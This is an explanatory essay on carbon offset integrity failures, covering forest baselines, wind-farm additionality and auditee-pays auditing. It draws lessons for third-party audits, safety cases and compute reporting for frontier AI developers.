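# What carbon offset integrity scandals teach about third-party AI safety certification

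## How carbon credits and AI safety claims are certified

A carbon credit is a certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or an equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas, kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. Companies and governments buy credits to offset their emissions. An airline that emits a million tonnes can buy a million credits and advertise its flights as carbon neutral. The trade grew rapidly in the mid-2000s under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. The main issuers have since created about 5.2 billion credits, according to *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* (Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi, 2025), a systematic review of the research on offsets. Nobody can test a tonne of gas that never entered the air the way a laboratory tests steel for strength, as the review points out, so buyers depend on certification.

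Companies that train AI models now face a similar demand. An AI developer may claim that its model will not help anyone build a weapon, or that thieves cannot copy the model from its servers, but outsiders can hardly check such claims without access to the company. Some AI developers already invite outside assessors, and a law in Illinois now requires outside audits. The carbon market has relied on paid outside checkers for about two decades, long enough for researchers to estimate how reliable the certificates were.

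### One credit from start to finish

A registry writes the crediting rules, approves projects and issues credits. Verra is one of the two largest registries in the voluntary market, where buyers take part by choice rather than to meet a legal cap. The steps here follow *Develop a VCS Project*, Verra's guide to the Verified Carbon Standard (VCS).

A company that wants to earn credits by protecting a forest becomes the project developer, the party that runs the project and sells the credits. It picks a methodology, which is a rulebook for calculating the credits from one kind of project, and writes a project description. Verra lists the project and takes public comments for thirty days. Then a carbon auditor, an accredited firm that checks projects against the registry's rules, examines the project description in a first audit called validation. If Verra accepts the result, it registers the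 project.

The project developer now runs the project, measures the results itself over a set period, and writes them up in a monitoring report. A carbon auditor checks the report, a step called verification. Verra then reviews the file again and issues credits, each with its own serial number. A credit may change hands several times before its last owner retires it, taking it out of circulation so that nobody can count the same tonne twice.

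Verra (2026) publishes its prices, so it is possible to follow the money as well.

| Step | Who pays | Who receives | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing | Project developer | Verra | $1,500 |
| Validation | Project developer | Carbon auditor | Private contract |
| Registration review | Project developer | Verra | $3,750 |
| Verification | Project developer | Carbon auditor | Private contract |
| Verification review | Project developer | Verra | $5,000, half of it an advance on issuance fees |
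| Issuance | Project developer | Verra | $0.23 per tonne claimed |
| Transfer | Account holder making the transfer | Verra | $0.02 per credit |
| Retirement | Account holder retiring the credit | Verra | $0.02 per credit |
| Yearly approval of auditors | Carbon auditor | Verra | $5,000 to $9,000 |

Verra's project developers, not the buyers of credits, hire and pay the auditors. ICVCM's *Continuous Improvement Work Program report* (2026) describes the same arrangement in most crediting programmes. (ICVCM is the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, which sets a voluntary quality threshold for credits.) An arrangement in which the audited party selects and pays its auditor is called auditee-pays. Romm and colleagues think it obviously gives auditors a strong incentive to please project developers. The rice and cookstove cases offer evidence on how far auditors act on that incentive.

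Romm and colleagues object that registries have incentives too, because they compete for market share and earn more when they issue more credits. Verra's current price list reduces this incentive a little, because Verra charges the $0.23 levy on the tonnes that a project developer claims. If it approves only 50,000 of 100,000 claimed tonnes, it still collects $23,000. But the levy is due only when credits are issued, so Verra collects no levy on a claim it rejects outright. A registry with stricter rules than its rivals would also presumably attract fewer claims.

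National accreditation bodies assess carbon auditors against international standards, and each registry also approves auditors itself and can suspend them. In 2025, ICVCM counted only about 80 approved auditors across 14 crediting programmes, and just 11 of them held approval from five or more programmes. Its working group wants registries to add site visits and checks on real-world conditions. A stricter version of this is the backcheck, in which someone independent remeasures a sample of what an auditor reported.

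A more basic limit is that carbon auditors, according to ICVCM, mainly assess conformity with stated criteria. If the criteria are lenient, an honest and competent auditor can pass a worthless credit, and outsiders will often assume it is good because it was verified. Bad credits can therefore come from bad auditing or from bad rules, which need different remedies.

### The formula, and the term nobody can measure

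The number of credits comes from a subtraction:

*credits = baseline emissions − project emissions − leakage − buffer deduction*

The baseline is the estimate of what would have happened without the project. ICVCM's *Core Carbon Principles* (2024) bases its official definition of a credit on the difference between a baseline scenario and the project, adjusted for leakage. The buffer deduction applies to projects that store carbon in land or underground. Under Verra's *VCS Standard* (2025), a risk assessment determines how many credits such a project must hand over to a buffer pool, a shared stock of unsold credits that insures against later losses.

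A landowner who takes money to leave a forest standing can illustrate the three standard ways in which a credit goes wrong.

- Additionality is the condition that the benefit would not have occurred without the credit. If the landowner never meant to cut the trees, the payment bought nothing.
- Leakage is harm that moves outside the boundary of measurement instead of disappearing. Here the timber company simply buys its logs from the next valley.
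- Non-permanence is the later loss of a benefit that somebody has already certified. The forest burns down ten years after the credits were sold.

A hypothetical example shows how much the number of credits depends on the baseline. Suppose a project developer estimates that a forest would have released 150,000 tonnes without the project. With the project it releases 40,000, and leakage accounts for another 10,000. That leaves a saving of 100,000 tonnes, and after a buffer deduction of 15,000 the developer has 85,000 credits to sell. If the true baseline was 75,000 tonnes, the real saving was only 25,000. Doubling the baseline has produced more than three credits for every tonne saved, because the full 75,000-tonne error was added to the estimated saving. Issuing more credits than the real reductions justify is called over-crediting.

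No instrument can directly detect an error in the baseline, because the baseline describes what would have happened without the project. Satellites can show that trees are standing, and a meter can record what leaves a chimney, but neither can measure emissions that never occurred. Verra instructs project developers to make conservative assumptions, which for the baseline means assuming lower emissions. But developers still have to guess what would have happened to decide which assumptions are conservative, and they profit from a higher baseline.

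Researchers who evaluate a project years later still have to estimate its baseline. They use similar places or facilities that sold no credits, which is much better than relying on the seller's forecast. For 26 forest projects that two research teams both evaluated, one team's figures implied that 10.5% of the credits were real and the other's implied 18.5%. The teams agreed that most of the credits were bad but agreed much less on which projects were worst, with a correlation of only 0.4 between their estimates for individual projects.

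### How many credits were real

That comparison comes from *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024), the broadest quantitative assessment of the market so far. Probst, Toetzke and colleagues searched for every study that had tested projects against a credible comparison, using an experiment or careful observational data. They found 14 studies covering 2,346 credited projects, and another 51 studies of similar interventions, such as handing out efficient stoves, that had issued no credits.

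For the credited projects they calculated a ratio:

*achievement ratio = A × I ÷ C*

C is the number of credits issued. I is the emission reduction, meaning the baseline minus project emissions and leakage. A is a factor for additionality that runs from 0 to 1. It needs to be separate from I because a project can measure its reductions perfectly and still deserve no credits. For example, a wind farm may displace coal power, but if its owners would have built it without the credits, A is zero and so is the ratio. The researchers then averaged the ratios within each project type, giving more weight to projects that had issued more credits.

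They estimate that less than 16% of the credits they examined represented real emission reductions. About 812 million of the 972 million credits, each for one tonne, probably did not. Those totals imply slightly more than 16% did, so the figure is best read as about a sixth. Results varied widely by project type. Projects destroying HFC-23, a potent waste gas from refrigerant production, achieved 68% of the reductions they were credited with. The share was 25% for avoided deforestation, 16% for destruction of the industrial gas SF6, and 11% for cookstoves. The underlying studies found no statistically significant reduction for wind power in China or for improved forest management in the United States.

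It would be a mistake to apply the 16% figure to the whole carbon credit market. It covers 19% of the credits issued by the main programmes, and these are not a random sample, because they come from the project types that researchers happened to have studied rigorously. For waste management, industrial manufacturing and carbon capture, Probst and colleagues found no study that met their criteria. They drew on 51 studies of uncredited interventions to discuss causes but left them out of the calculation. Where a study found no significant effect, they entered a zero, which is defensible but harsh, since a real effect can be too small for a study to distinguish from chance.

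Other choices raise the result. The calculation leaves out non-permanence and double counting, and several of the underlying studies ignored leakage. Probst and colleagues regard 812 million as a lower bound on the number of bad credits, partly for this reason and partly because other research finds problems in project types they could not cover. That seems fair on balance. The exact percentage could change considerably and the credits they examined would still be poor.

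In a later review, Romm and colleagues also conclude that the most widely used offset programmes overestimate their effect, often by a factor of five to ten or more. Their review is only partly independent confirmation, because it counts the 2024 assessment among its evidence. The older studies it cites are stronger independent evidence. A 2016 analysis for the European Commission concluded that 85% of the projects it covered in the Clean Development Mechanism, the largest crediting scheme under the Kyoto Protocol, had a low likelihood of being both additional and correctly measured, while only 2% had a high likelihood. Romm and colleagues also identify a few better prospects, including landfill gas capture, certain cookstove methods and some technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

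All of these credits went through a process that included third-party auditing. To explain the overestimated climate impact, Probst and colleagues point to project developers who pick favourable data and to methodologies that let them. In the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Climate Impact of Carbon Crediting Projects Is Substantially Overestimated*, Lambert Schneider, one of the researchers, emphasises the rules and criticises crediting programmes for giving project developers too much flexibility.

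### Three ways to certify claims about AI

The nearest AI counterpart to a carbon audit is the AI audit, an outside check of an AI developer's safety claims and practices that uses non-public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for such audits of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models. An auditor might test a model before release, read internal records and interview staff. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches the first. Only the fourth would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and nobody yet knows how to achieve it. According to the paper, philanthropists and the AI developers themselves fund the assessors, mostly under private contracts negotiated one at a time. An assessor who hopes to see the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with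 the company that owns it. This is close to auditee-pays, but assessors depend on the company for access to its models as well as for any money it provides.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the technique in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers in safety-critical industries keep the document up to date from first design to decommissioning. A safety case starts with a claim, such as that a chatbot gives a would-be poisoner no meaningful help, and then presents the reasoning and test results that support it. In this example, "no meaningful help" means no more than the person could have got without the chatbot, which is the baseline. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) explains why the method does not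 transfer easily to AI. A reactor has fixed boundaries and known ways of failing, while an AI model's behaviour varies with the prompt, and its risks change whenever someone retrains it or connects it to new tools.

Compute reporting is simpler. Compute is the computation used to train a model, and a compute threshold is the number of operations above which legal duties apply. The European Union's AI Act uses such a threshold, as did a 2023 US executive order that the next administration revoked in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime can independently confirm by technical means the numbers AI developers report. Even an honest report can mislead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a training run declared at 10^25 operations in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, because they repeated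 some calculations to save memory. Still, the chips performed a definite number of operations, so compute is more like the gas in a chimney than like a carbon project's baseline. The harder problem may be that the rules count the wrong quantity. Brundage and colleagues note that early rules focused on the first phase of training, while later training and the computation a model uses when answering have both grown in importance.

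The analogy between carbon credits and these three instruments has to be tested case by case. AI safety has no unit like the tonne, and an AI developer cannot buy another company's surplus to cover its own shortfall. The people who rely on the certificates also have different incentives. Romm and colleagues observe that many buyers of carbon credits had little to lose from a bad credit and were glad of the low price. An insurer that covers an AI developer on the basis of an audit, however, could lose money if the audit is wrong, so it has a reason to want a strict auditor.

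## Rainforest protection credits: baselines chosen by the seller

A forest protection project earns credits for trees that somebody would otherwise have cut down. The industry calls these projects REDD+, short for "reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation". Under Verra's older rules, the project developer supplied the estimate of how much forest would have been cut down without the project.

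### How the forecast worked

The project developer used past forest loss in a reference region outside the project to predict future loss inside it. The developer drew the region's boundary, measured how much forest it had lost over a past period, generally ten years, and fitted a model that projected those losses into the future. According to Verra, developers and their local partners based this work mainly on extensive knowledge of the area, and a carbon auditor then validated the baseline.

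Project developers could also choose which rulebook, or methodology, to follow. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out what each of the four older Verra methodologies allowed. The "drivers" in the table are conditions that make clearing more likely, such as easy access.

| Methodology | Required similarity of reference region to project | Permitted forecasts | Projects studied |
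|---|---|---|---|
| VM0006 | Drivers within 10% of the project's range | Regression or historical average | 11 |
| VM0007 | Drivers within 20% | Regression, historical average or population growth | 15 |
| VM0009 | No defined requirement | Logistic regression | 3 |
| VM0015 | Drivers within 10% | Regression, historical average or simulation | 15 |

To see how much depends on these choices, imagine a forest of 100,000 hectares. The project developer forecasts that it will lose 2.0% a year, or 2,000 hectares. With the project in place it loses 0.4%, or 400 hectares, so the project earns credits for 1,600. But suppose the forest would really have lost only 0.5%, or 500 hectares. Then the project saved 100. Leaving aside leakage and the buffer pool:

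*credited gain = 2.0 − 0.4 = 1.6 percentage points*

*real gain = 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 percentage points*

*over-crediting = 1.6 ÷ 0.1 = 16 times*

The forecast can rise from 0.5% to 2.0% without any outrageous choices. It takes a reference region that loses forest twice as fast as the project area would have, and a trend line that doubles the rate again. Verra stresses that it issues credits only for verified results, but measuring actual losses accurately doesn't help in this example, because the error is entirely in the forecast.

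Later evaluations of the project are also sensitive to small errors in the baseline. If the true baseline was 0.6% instead of 0.5%, the project over-credited by a factor of eight, and if it was 0.4%, the project saved nothing. An exact over-crediting ratio for a single project is therefore not very reliable. The conclusion that most of the credits were bad is much more reliable, because even half of them could be real only if the true baseline was a forest loss of 1.2% a year.

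### A comparison built from unprotected forest

The best-known attempt to estimate the true baselines is a 2023 preprint by West, Wunder and colleagues, *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*. Lead author Thales West used to audit carbon projects. The preprint covers 27 Verra projects in Peru, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania, Zambia and Cambodia. *Science* later published a peer-reviewed version, *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work*, which covers 26 project sites and reaches the same conclusion.

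West and colleagues used synthetic controls, which are weighted averages of several unprotected places. They chose the weights so that each average resembled the protected place before protection began. An average of several forests might match the project well even if no single forest does.

For each project, the researchers placed 1,000 circles at random across the country, each as large as the project. They kept only circles under similar pressure, as measured by deforestation in the surrounding ten kilometres. An algorithm then picked a few of these circles and weighted them so that their combination, called a synthetic control, matched the project's past deforestation and other characteristics. The synthetic control's forest loss after the project's start date served as the baseline. Unlike a forecast, this baseline reflects events after the project starts. If crop prices collapse and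 farmers everywhere stop clearing land, the synthetic control loses less forest too.

To check the method, the researchers built controls from the first half of the pre-project years and tested whether these tracked the project area through the second half. They also ran the procedure on unprotected circular areas, where any apparent effect must be noise, and counted a project as successful only if its effect was distinguishable from that noise.

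Five sites had poor matches and were dropped. Of the remaining 26, only six showed a significant reduction in deforestation. Half of the Peruvian sites did, along with one of seven in Colombia and one of two in Cambodia, but none in the three African countries.

Eighteen projects had published enough data to calculate credits. Their own forecasts implied up to 89 million credits by 2020, about 63 million of them from projects with no significant effect. For the other projects, West and colleagues replaced the forecast with the synthetic control, which left 5.5 million credits, or 6.2% of the 89 million.

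Counting every statistically insignificant result as zero is harsh, as it was in the market-wide assessment by Probst and colleagues. The regional averages do not depend on that rule, and they also show reductions far smaller than the losses the baselines had forecast. In Peru, the projects reduced deforestation by an estimated 686 hectares a year on average, while their baselines had forecast losses of 3,661. The African projects reduced it by 412 hectares against a forecast of 2,700, and the Colombian projects by 49 against 2,550.

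In an earlier study of 12 projects in the Brazilian Amazon, West and other researchers had found similarly exaggerated forecasts. Brazil's crackdown on deforestation after 2004 partly explained those, because forecasts based on earlier years came out too high. The six countries in the later study saw no comparable decline in deforestation. To explain the high forecasts there, West and colleagues suggest that some project developers honestly misjudged the threat, that baselines typically stayed fixed for ten years while conditions changed, and that some developers may have inflated the numbers to sell more credits. Deforestation data alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

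### What the journalists added

On 18 and 19 January 2023 the *Guardian*, the German weekly *Die Zeit* and the investigative outlet SourceMaterial published a nine-month investigation. The journalists themselves calculated the figure behind the headline claim that more than 90% of Verra's rainforest credits were worthless. SourceMaterial's *The Carbon Con* (2023) explains that they combined data from West's Brazilian study and the new preprint, then looked up how many credits each project had received. For 29 projects with about 95 million credits, they concluded that 94% probably represented no real reduction.

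They also used a separate Cambridge team's data on 32 projects, 19 of which were also in the first group. They calculated that the 32 projects had exaggerated the deforestation they prevented by 406% on average, although six had not exaggerated it.

The percentages added little to what West and colleagues had already found. The reporting on how the rules were written was newer and matters more for certification. VM0015, one of the most frequently used methodologies, began as a 2008 proposal from Lucio Pedroni, who ran an offsetting consultancy. Kyle Holland, an auditor who reviewed it for Verra, warned that it would "grossly overestimate deforestation" and proposed a change. Verra's final version let project developers use either Holland's amended method or the original.

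At Kariba in Zimbabwe, the Swiss company South Pole first estimated that its project would prevent 52 million tonnes of emissions, then raised this to 197 million. South Pole told SourceMaterial that it had initially made Verra's model more conservative, but that Verra objected and ordered it to redo the calculation. Verra declined to comment on this. If South Pole's account is right, Verra nearly quadrupled the estimate by enforcing its methodology.

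Verra called the investigation's claims "absolutely incorrect", and its chief executive stood down soon afterwards, according to The Conversation's *Worthless forest carbon offsets risk exacerbating climate change*. Swinfield and colleagues say the controversy over forest credits contributed to a fall of more than $1.1 billion in the voluntary market's value that year.

### Verra's reply and the scientific critique

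Verra published a technical review on 31 January and announced it under the title *Patently Unreliable* (2023). Verra objected that the synthetic controls relied on simple physical features such as slope and distance from cities, and ignored forest type, farming practices and access to markets. It also argued that the control areas were too few and faced little threat of clearing, and that the satellite data were unsuitable. Its complaint that the journalists had not published their analysis was fair, because nobody else could check it.

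Verra accepted synthetic controls in principle, calling them "novel and useful" and adopting them for some of its own newer methodologies. It also preferred the Cambridge study, which had found that projects cut deforestation by 47% in their first five years. But a project can achieve a cut that large and still sell mostly bad credits if its forecast of deforestation without the project is too high. West and colleagues point out that the Cambridge study put average deforestation at about 0.2% a year in the projects and 0.4% in similar unprotected forest. A project with those results and a 2.0% forecast would receive credits for preventing 1.8 percentage points of deforestation when it had prevented 0.2, nine times as many credits as it should.

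In December, Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) published a more detailed critique, *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, which called for the *Science* paper to be retracted or heavily revised. Several of them worked for Space Intelligence, a company in Edinburgh, and one sat on a Verra advisory group, but their arguments can be judged on their merits.

They first attack the satellite map, a global dataset whose creators warn against using it to measure areas directly. A map that misses some clearing and wrongly flags some intact forest will shrink the difference between a project and its control. If the error rates are the same in both places, then:

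*measured difference = true difference × (detection rate − false alarm rate)*

One study of drier African forests found that the map detected 19% of real clearing and falsely flagged 8% of stable forest. The multiplier is the difference, 0.11, so a project that stopped all deforestation would appear to have stopped only 11% of it. For wet tropical forests, the map's creators report a detection rate of 83% and a false-positive rate of 0.2%. The multiplier is then 0.83, so the map would understate the project's effect by 17%.

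The first of these corrections seems to give an implausible result. Mitchard and colleagues note that it would raise the African projects' measured effectiveness from 16% to well over 100%. The projects would then have prevented more deforestation than their own baselines had predicted in total. The baselines could have been too low, but that is hard to believe because the project developers wrote them.

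Their criticism of the matching is stronger. For one rainforest project in the Democratic Republic of Congo, three of the four control areas were in savanna woodland, and the fourth was more than 600 kilometres away. The project area lay entirely inside a logging concession and none of the controls did, although the project was meant to stop that concession from becoming active.

Mitchard and colleagues also found the validation test too easy to pass. It allowed an error of up to 0.5% of the project's area, which for some sites was more than all the deforestation before the project began. Of 30 sites, 24 failed at least one of two stricter tests. The results were also too unstable to support a verdict on an individual project. Removing a single filtering step from the method reversed the result for seven sites. One Colombian project went from 7,000 hectares less deforestation than its control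 to 2,500 hectares more.

Finally, Mitchard and colleagues identify two calculation errors. West and colleagues had compared their estimates with the roughly 89 million credits that project developers originally expected, rather than the roughly 65 million that Verra had issued. When converting hectares into credits, they had also included deforestation from before the projects began. Correcting both errors raises the share of real credits in the *Science* version from 6.1% to 9.8%. Also applying the wet-forest map correction would raise it to roughly 12%. Mitchard and colleagues concede that 9.8% is far from 100%, but argue that poor data and poor matching probably hid further benefits.

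West has since responded to parts of this in papers with other researchers. In *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation* (2025), West, Alford-Jones and colleagues accepted that after-the-fact evaluations are sensitive to the choice of method and that no single method is definitive. They rejected Verra's claim to superior local knowledge, writing that project developers almost always built their baselines from satellite images with no input from local people.

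One exception was the Suruí project in Brazil, which worked with Indigenous people to model future deforestation. Of the 12 Brazilian baselines in West's earlier study, its baseline was the only one whose trend matched the synthetic control. The project still failed when illegal miners and ranchers moved into the territory. An accurate baseline does not protect a forest, but it stops the developer from selling credits for protection that never happened.

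### Larger samples, similar answer

Two larger studies provide evidence on the dispute beyond West's 2023 controls. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*, applied synthetic controls to 52 projects in 12 countries. They estimated that 13.2% of tradable credits were real and that 19% of projects met their reported targets. iDiv, a German research centre where one of the researchers works, reports about 35 million real credits out of as many as 228 million issued, a slightly higher share of 15%. Some projects did very well, particularly in Brazil, but 11 of the 66 project units lost more forest than their controls.

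Swinfield and colleagues, including West, combined six evaluations covering 44 projects and found that 36 had reduced deforestation, though only 12 of the reductions were statistically significant. The projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5), so about 9% of the claimed benefit was real. A few very large projects account for much of the excess, and without the nine projects that issued the most credits, the ratio falls to about four. Two projects in Madagascar and one in Peru had claimed too little.

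Most projects probably did some good, which the early headlines obscured, but these results largely confirm that most of the credits did not represent real emission reductions. Estimates of the real share still range only from about 6% to the 25% that Probst and colleagues calculated for avoided deforestation. The studies are not fully independent, since the 2026 synthesis includes both of West's earlier studies and the work of Tang's team. But it also includes evaluations that used a different satellite map and compared small plots or individual pixels instead of whole projects. The flaws that Mitchard and colleagues found are unlikely to have produced the same answer in those evaluations.

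Swinfield and colleagues tested the complaint about satellite data. In 36 project areas, a European Union forest map showed a median loss of 0.26% a year, higher than the 0.17% in the project developers' own figures. This does not fully settle the matter, because West's 2023 study used a different global map. The researchers also could not repeat the test in the reference regions, because the project documents did not report deforestation rates there.

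For the 17 projects whose reference regions could also be examined, those regions were generally easier to reach and less forested than the projects they stood in for. Even an adjacent reference region can face a different level of threat. One Peruvian project was right next to its reference region, but the average travel time was about 14 hours to the region and over 25 to the project. The region was also 78% forested, compared with 95% for the project.

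The researchers then started from the independent estimate for those 17 projects and swapped in the project developers' inputs one at a time.

| Inputs used | Median avoided deforestation, % a year |
|---|---|
| Independent estimate | 0.18 |
| With the project's own figure for losses inside the project | 0.20 |
| With the project's reference region as well | 0.64 |
| After adjusting that region's losses to the project's style of map | 0.35 |
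| With the project's forecasting model, giving the certified figure | 0.95 |

The choice of reference region raised the estimate considerably, and the forecasting model raised it even more. The map adjustment lowered it, because the project developers' maps tended to detect less clearing. The exact split is uncertain with only 17 projects, and the researchers attributed whatever the other steps did not explain to the models. Still, the measurement of losses inside the project, the easiest part to audit, explained only about 2% of the gap.

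### An accurate audit of a bad forecast

An honest carbon auditor could still approve most of these baselines. The auditor can check that the reference region falls within the permitted 10% or 20%, that the historical data cover the right years and that the model is on the approved list. None of these checks shows that the forecast is accurate. West and colleagues cite an examination of nine projects that had scored their models on how well they reproduced past deforestation, with 100% a perfect match. The best score was 11.7%, and three were below 1%. Many baselines with scores this low still passed validation under the market's standards.

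Holland's warning about VM0015 shows why a stricter auditor might not have helped much. Once Verra had approved both versions of the method, an auditor who thought the original version exaggerated deforestation had no obvious grounds to reject a project that used it. The right time to raise that objection was when Verra wrote the rules, and Holland had already done so then.

Auditors would have learned more by testing how much the baseline changed when the project developer made other permitted choices. Swinfield and colleagues found that for most projects, a different approved methodology, or the same one with different settings, could have given a more credible baseline. For four projects, VM0006 produced estimates that did not differ significantly from the independent ones. If auditors had been required to report the full range of permitted baselines, they would have exposed the problem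 before Verra issued any credits. The same test could be applied when an AI developer picks the baseline for its own risk assessment. Verra's replacement rules no longer let project developers choose the reference region, but a Verra spokesman told SourceMaterial that it would be impossible to rescind older credits if the issuers had followed the rules in force at the time.

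## Wind farm credits: projects that would have been built anyway

The baseline for a wind farm is simpler than for a forest. It depends mostly on whether anyone would have built the farm without the credits. The rest is easy to measure, because a meter records the electricity and a standard factor for the local grid converts it into tonnes of carbon dioxide.

Most of the evidence comes from the UN's Clean Development Mechanism, which let rich countries meet part of their Kyoto targets by paying for emission cuts in developing ones. Its Executive Board acted as a registry. A project developer had to get approval from the host country's government, hire a carbon auditor, and then apply to the Board.

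### How to fail a profitability test on purpose

The Clean Development Mechanism's *Tool for the demonstration and assessment of additionality* (2012) sets out the standard procedure. The developer must list the legal alternatives to the project, pass either an investment analysis or a barrier analysis, and then pass a check on common practice.

In the investment analysis, the project developer usually calculates the internal rate of return. This is the discount rate at which the project's future income exactly covers its cost:

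*construction cost = sum over all years of (income − running costs) ÷ (1 + rate of return)^year*

The calculation leaves out any income from credits. The developer then compares the result with a benchmark, the return investors would normally demand from such a project. If the return is below the benchmark, the project counts as unattractive without credits, which is what the developer needs to show.

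Suppose a wind farm costs $100 million to build and $1.6 million a year to maintain, and will run for 20 years. The benchmark rate of return is 12%.

| | What the company expects | What it writes in the application |
|---|---|---|
| Output, as a share of the theoretical maximum | 20.0% | 18.9% |
| Yearly electricity sales | $15.4 million | $14.6 million |
| Yearly income after maintenance | $13.8 million | $13.0 million |
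| Rate of return | 12.5% | 11.5% |
| Result of the test | Fails: viable without credits | Passes: needs credits |

Lowering the assumed output by about 5% is enough. *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?* (Cames, Harthan and colleagues, 2016), a study for the European Commission, reports that credits typically add two to three percentage points to the return on wind power. A farm that needed no help would therefore earn around 15% with credits.

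The rules require the auditor to check whether all the applicant's data and assumptions are reliable. The auditor can look up the turbine price in the contract and redo the arithmetic. But nobody knows in advance how hard the wind will blow at a site, and 18.9% and 20% are both ordinary forecasts. To refute the lower one, the auditor would have to show that the company believed the higher one, and the best evidence of that is probably the forecast the company gave its bank. Cames and colleagues note that some project developers reported preparing one investment analysis for the UN and another for their lenders. The mechanism did not require applicants to declare that their figures were true.

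As a safeguard, project developers had to vary their main assumptions and show that the conclusion still held. In the example, raising the stated output by 10% lifts the return well above 12%, so the application should fail. But when Cames and colleagues examined 30 randomly selected projects, they found that nearly all the applicants had dismissed even a 10% variation as implausible, and none had varied two assumptions at once.

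They also found signs that applicants chose inputs to suit the result. Nearly all Chinese wind projects used the same 8% benchmark, taken from government rules of 2002 and 2003. Most reported returns of 6% to 7% without credits. With credits, many came out at or just above 8%, and very few just below. About 70 of the weakest projects reached the benchmark by assuming credit prices as high as €17, when the median assumption across all registered projects was €10. This evidence is indirect, because a high credit price makes the credits look decisive but cannot make a profitable farm look unprofitable, and projects that would have missed 8% even with credits may never have applied. Still, it suggests that some applicants worked backwards from the benchmark.

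### Barriers and common practice

An applicant could avoid the profitability question by choosing the barrier analysis. It then had to show that some obstacle, such as a shortage of trained workers or an unproven technology, would stop the project without the credits but would not stop at least one alternative. Every investment faces obstacles, so this proved little. About 24% of the projects registered before 2010 relied on barriers alone. In late 2009 the Board told applicants to express barriers as costs wherever possible and include them in the investment analysis, and the share then fell to 1% or 2%. This was an improvement, although applicants could manipulate the investment analysis too.

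The common practice check relies on facts about the whole industry instead of one company's forecasts, but applicants could still make wind power look rare. Under the Board's 2011 guidelines, a technology was common practice if more than three comparable plants used it and they made up more than 20% of all comparable plants. Applicants left other projects in the mechanism out of the count. By 2012, those projects made up about 90% of China's wind capacity, so an applicant could exclude nearly all of it. Applicants could also argue for a comparison area smaller than the whole country, and 24 of the 30 applicants in another sample did. In nine of those 30 cases, the auditor's report only repeated the applicant's claims.

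Auditors could have caught some of the bad claims. Romm and colleagues cite a random sample from Joint Implementation, a sister scheme for countries with their own Kyoto targets, where the audited party also chose and paid the auditor. Of the sampled projects approved by Bureau Veritas, the largest auditor, 77% had implausible additionality claims, compared with 12% for the other auditors. Part of the gap could reflect the countries and project types that each firm handled, but it is too large for missing information to explain all of it. Bureau Veritas's market share grew over time.

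### Better than the farm next door

In *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) tested additionality without estimating any project's profits. They looked for wind farms that received credits despite being plainly more attractive than farms investors had built without credits. If the worse farm was built without credits, the better one presumably would have been too.

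In this comparison, one wind farm counts as better than another if it has at least as much capacity, stands in a spot at least as windy, and is no farther from a grid connection. Both must come from the same Indian state and year, so that they face much the same electricity prices and taxes. In 2011, for example, a 91.8-megawatt farm at Jangi in Gujarat received support from the Clean Development Mechanism. That same year, investors completed a 7.5-megawatt farm without support ten miles away at Surajbari, though it had about 5% less wind power per unit of capacity and was three miles farther from the nearest substation.

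The data cover 1,346 Indian wind farms from 1992 to 2013, of which 476 registered for credits. For 257 of those, Calel and colleagues found at least one unsubsidised farm that was worse on these measures. These 257 farms accounted for 52% of the approved credits, or about 27 million of 53 million. The researchers deliberately picked a country and technology for which analysts had expected the mechanism to work well.

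The researchers call the 52% a lower bound, because a farm can be viable without having an obviously worse neighbour. But this assumes the comparison is fair. A large farm might have had hidden costs, such as trouble raising money, that made it a worse investment than it looked, so they repeated the analysis under stricter conditions.

| Condition | Credits to farms that probably needed no help |
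|---|---|
| Main result | 27 million |
| Unsubsidised farm must be worse by a factor of 1.2 on all three measures | 16 million |
| Count only the capacity matched by the next largest worse farm | 8 million |
| Compare only farms in the same village and year | 4 million |

The last figure is low mainly because few villages had both kinds of farm. Even so, the range shows that 52% is a lower bound only if size, wind and distance capture most of what matters to an investor. Another check suggests that they do. About 200 approved applications had no matching wind farm, perhaps because many of the projects were unprofitable even with credits. Only 6.8% of these would have counted as obviously viable, compared with 54% of the registered farms that investors built.

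Calel and colleagues also compared the mechanism with a lottery. Had the Board picked wind farms at random, the obviously viable ones would have received fewer credits in 996 of 1,000 draws. This result is less robust than the main one, because the lottery did better only about 30% of the time when they counted only part of each farm's capacity. Still, a screening process with auditors and an expert board should easily beat a lottery, and under most of the conditions it did not.

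One reason is that hardly anyone was screening for additionality. A 2008 US diplomatic cable reported that an Indian official had admitted the national authority took the project developer "at his word" on additionality. The authority preferred projects that contributed most to development, which tended to be big farms in windy places. Auditors then recommended nearly every application that a host government had approved. The Board had to decide roughly five cases per working day, and it approved more than 95% of them.

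### Rating the whole portfolio

Cames and colleagues looked beyond a single technology and country. They reviewed the mechanism's rules, examined samples of project documents, and rated each project type. The 85% figure that Romm and colleagues cite comes from these ratings.

| Likelihood that credits are additional and correctly measured | Project types | Share of projects | Share of potential credits, 2013–2020 |
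|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Wind, hydropower, waste heat recovery, fuel switching, cookstoves, efficient lighting | 85% | 73% |
| Medium | Biomass power, landfill gas, coal mine methane, adipic acid, older HFC-23 projects | 13% | 20% |
| High | Nitric acid, newer HFC-23 projects | 2% | 7% |

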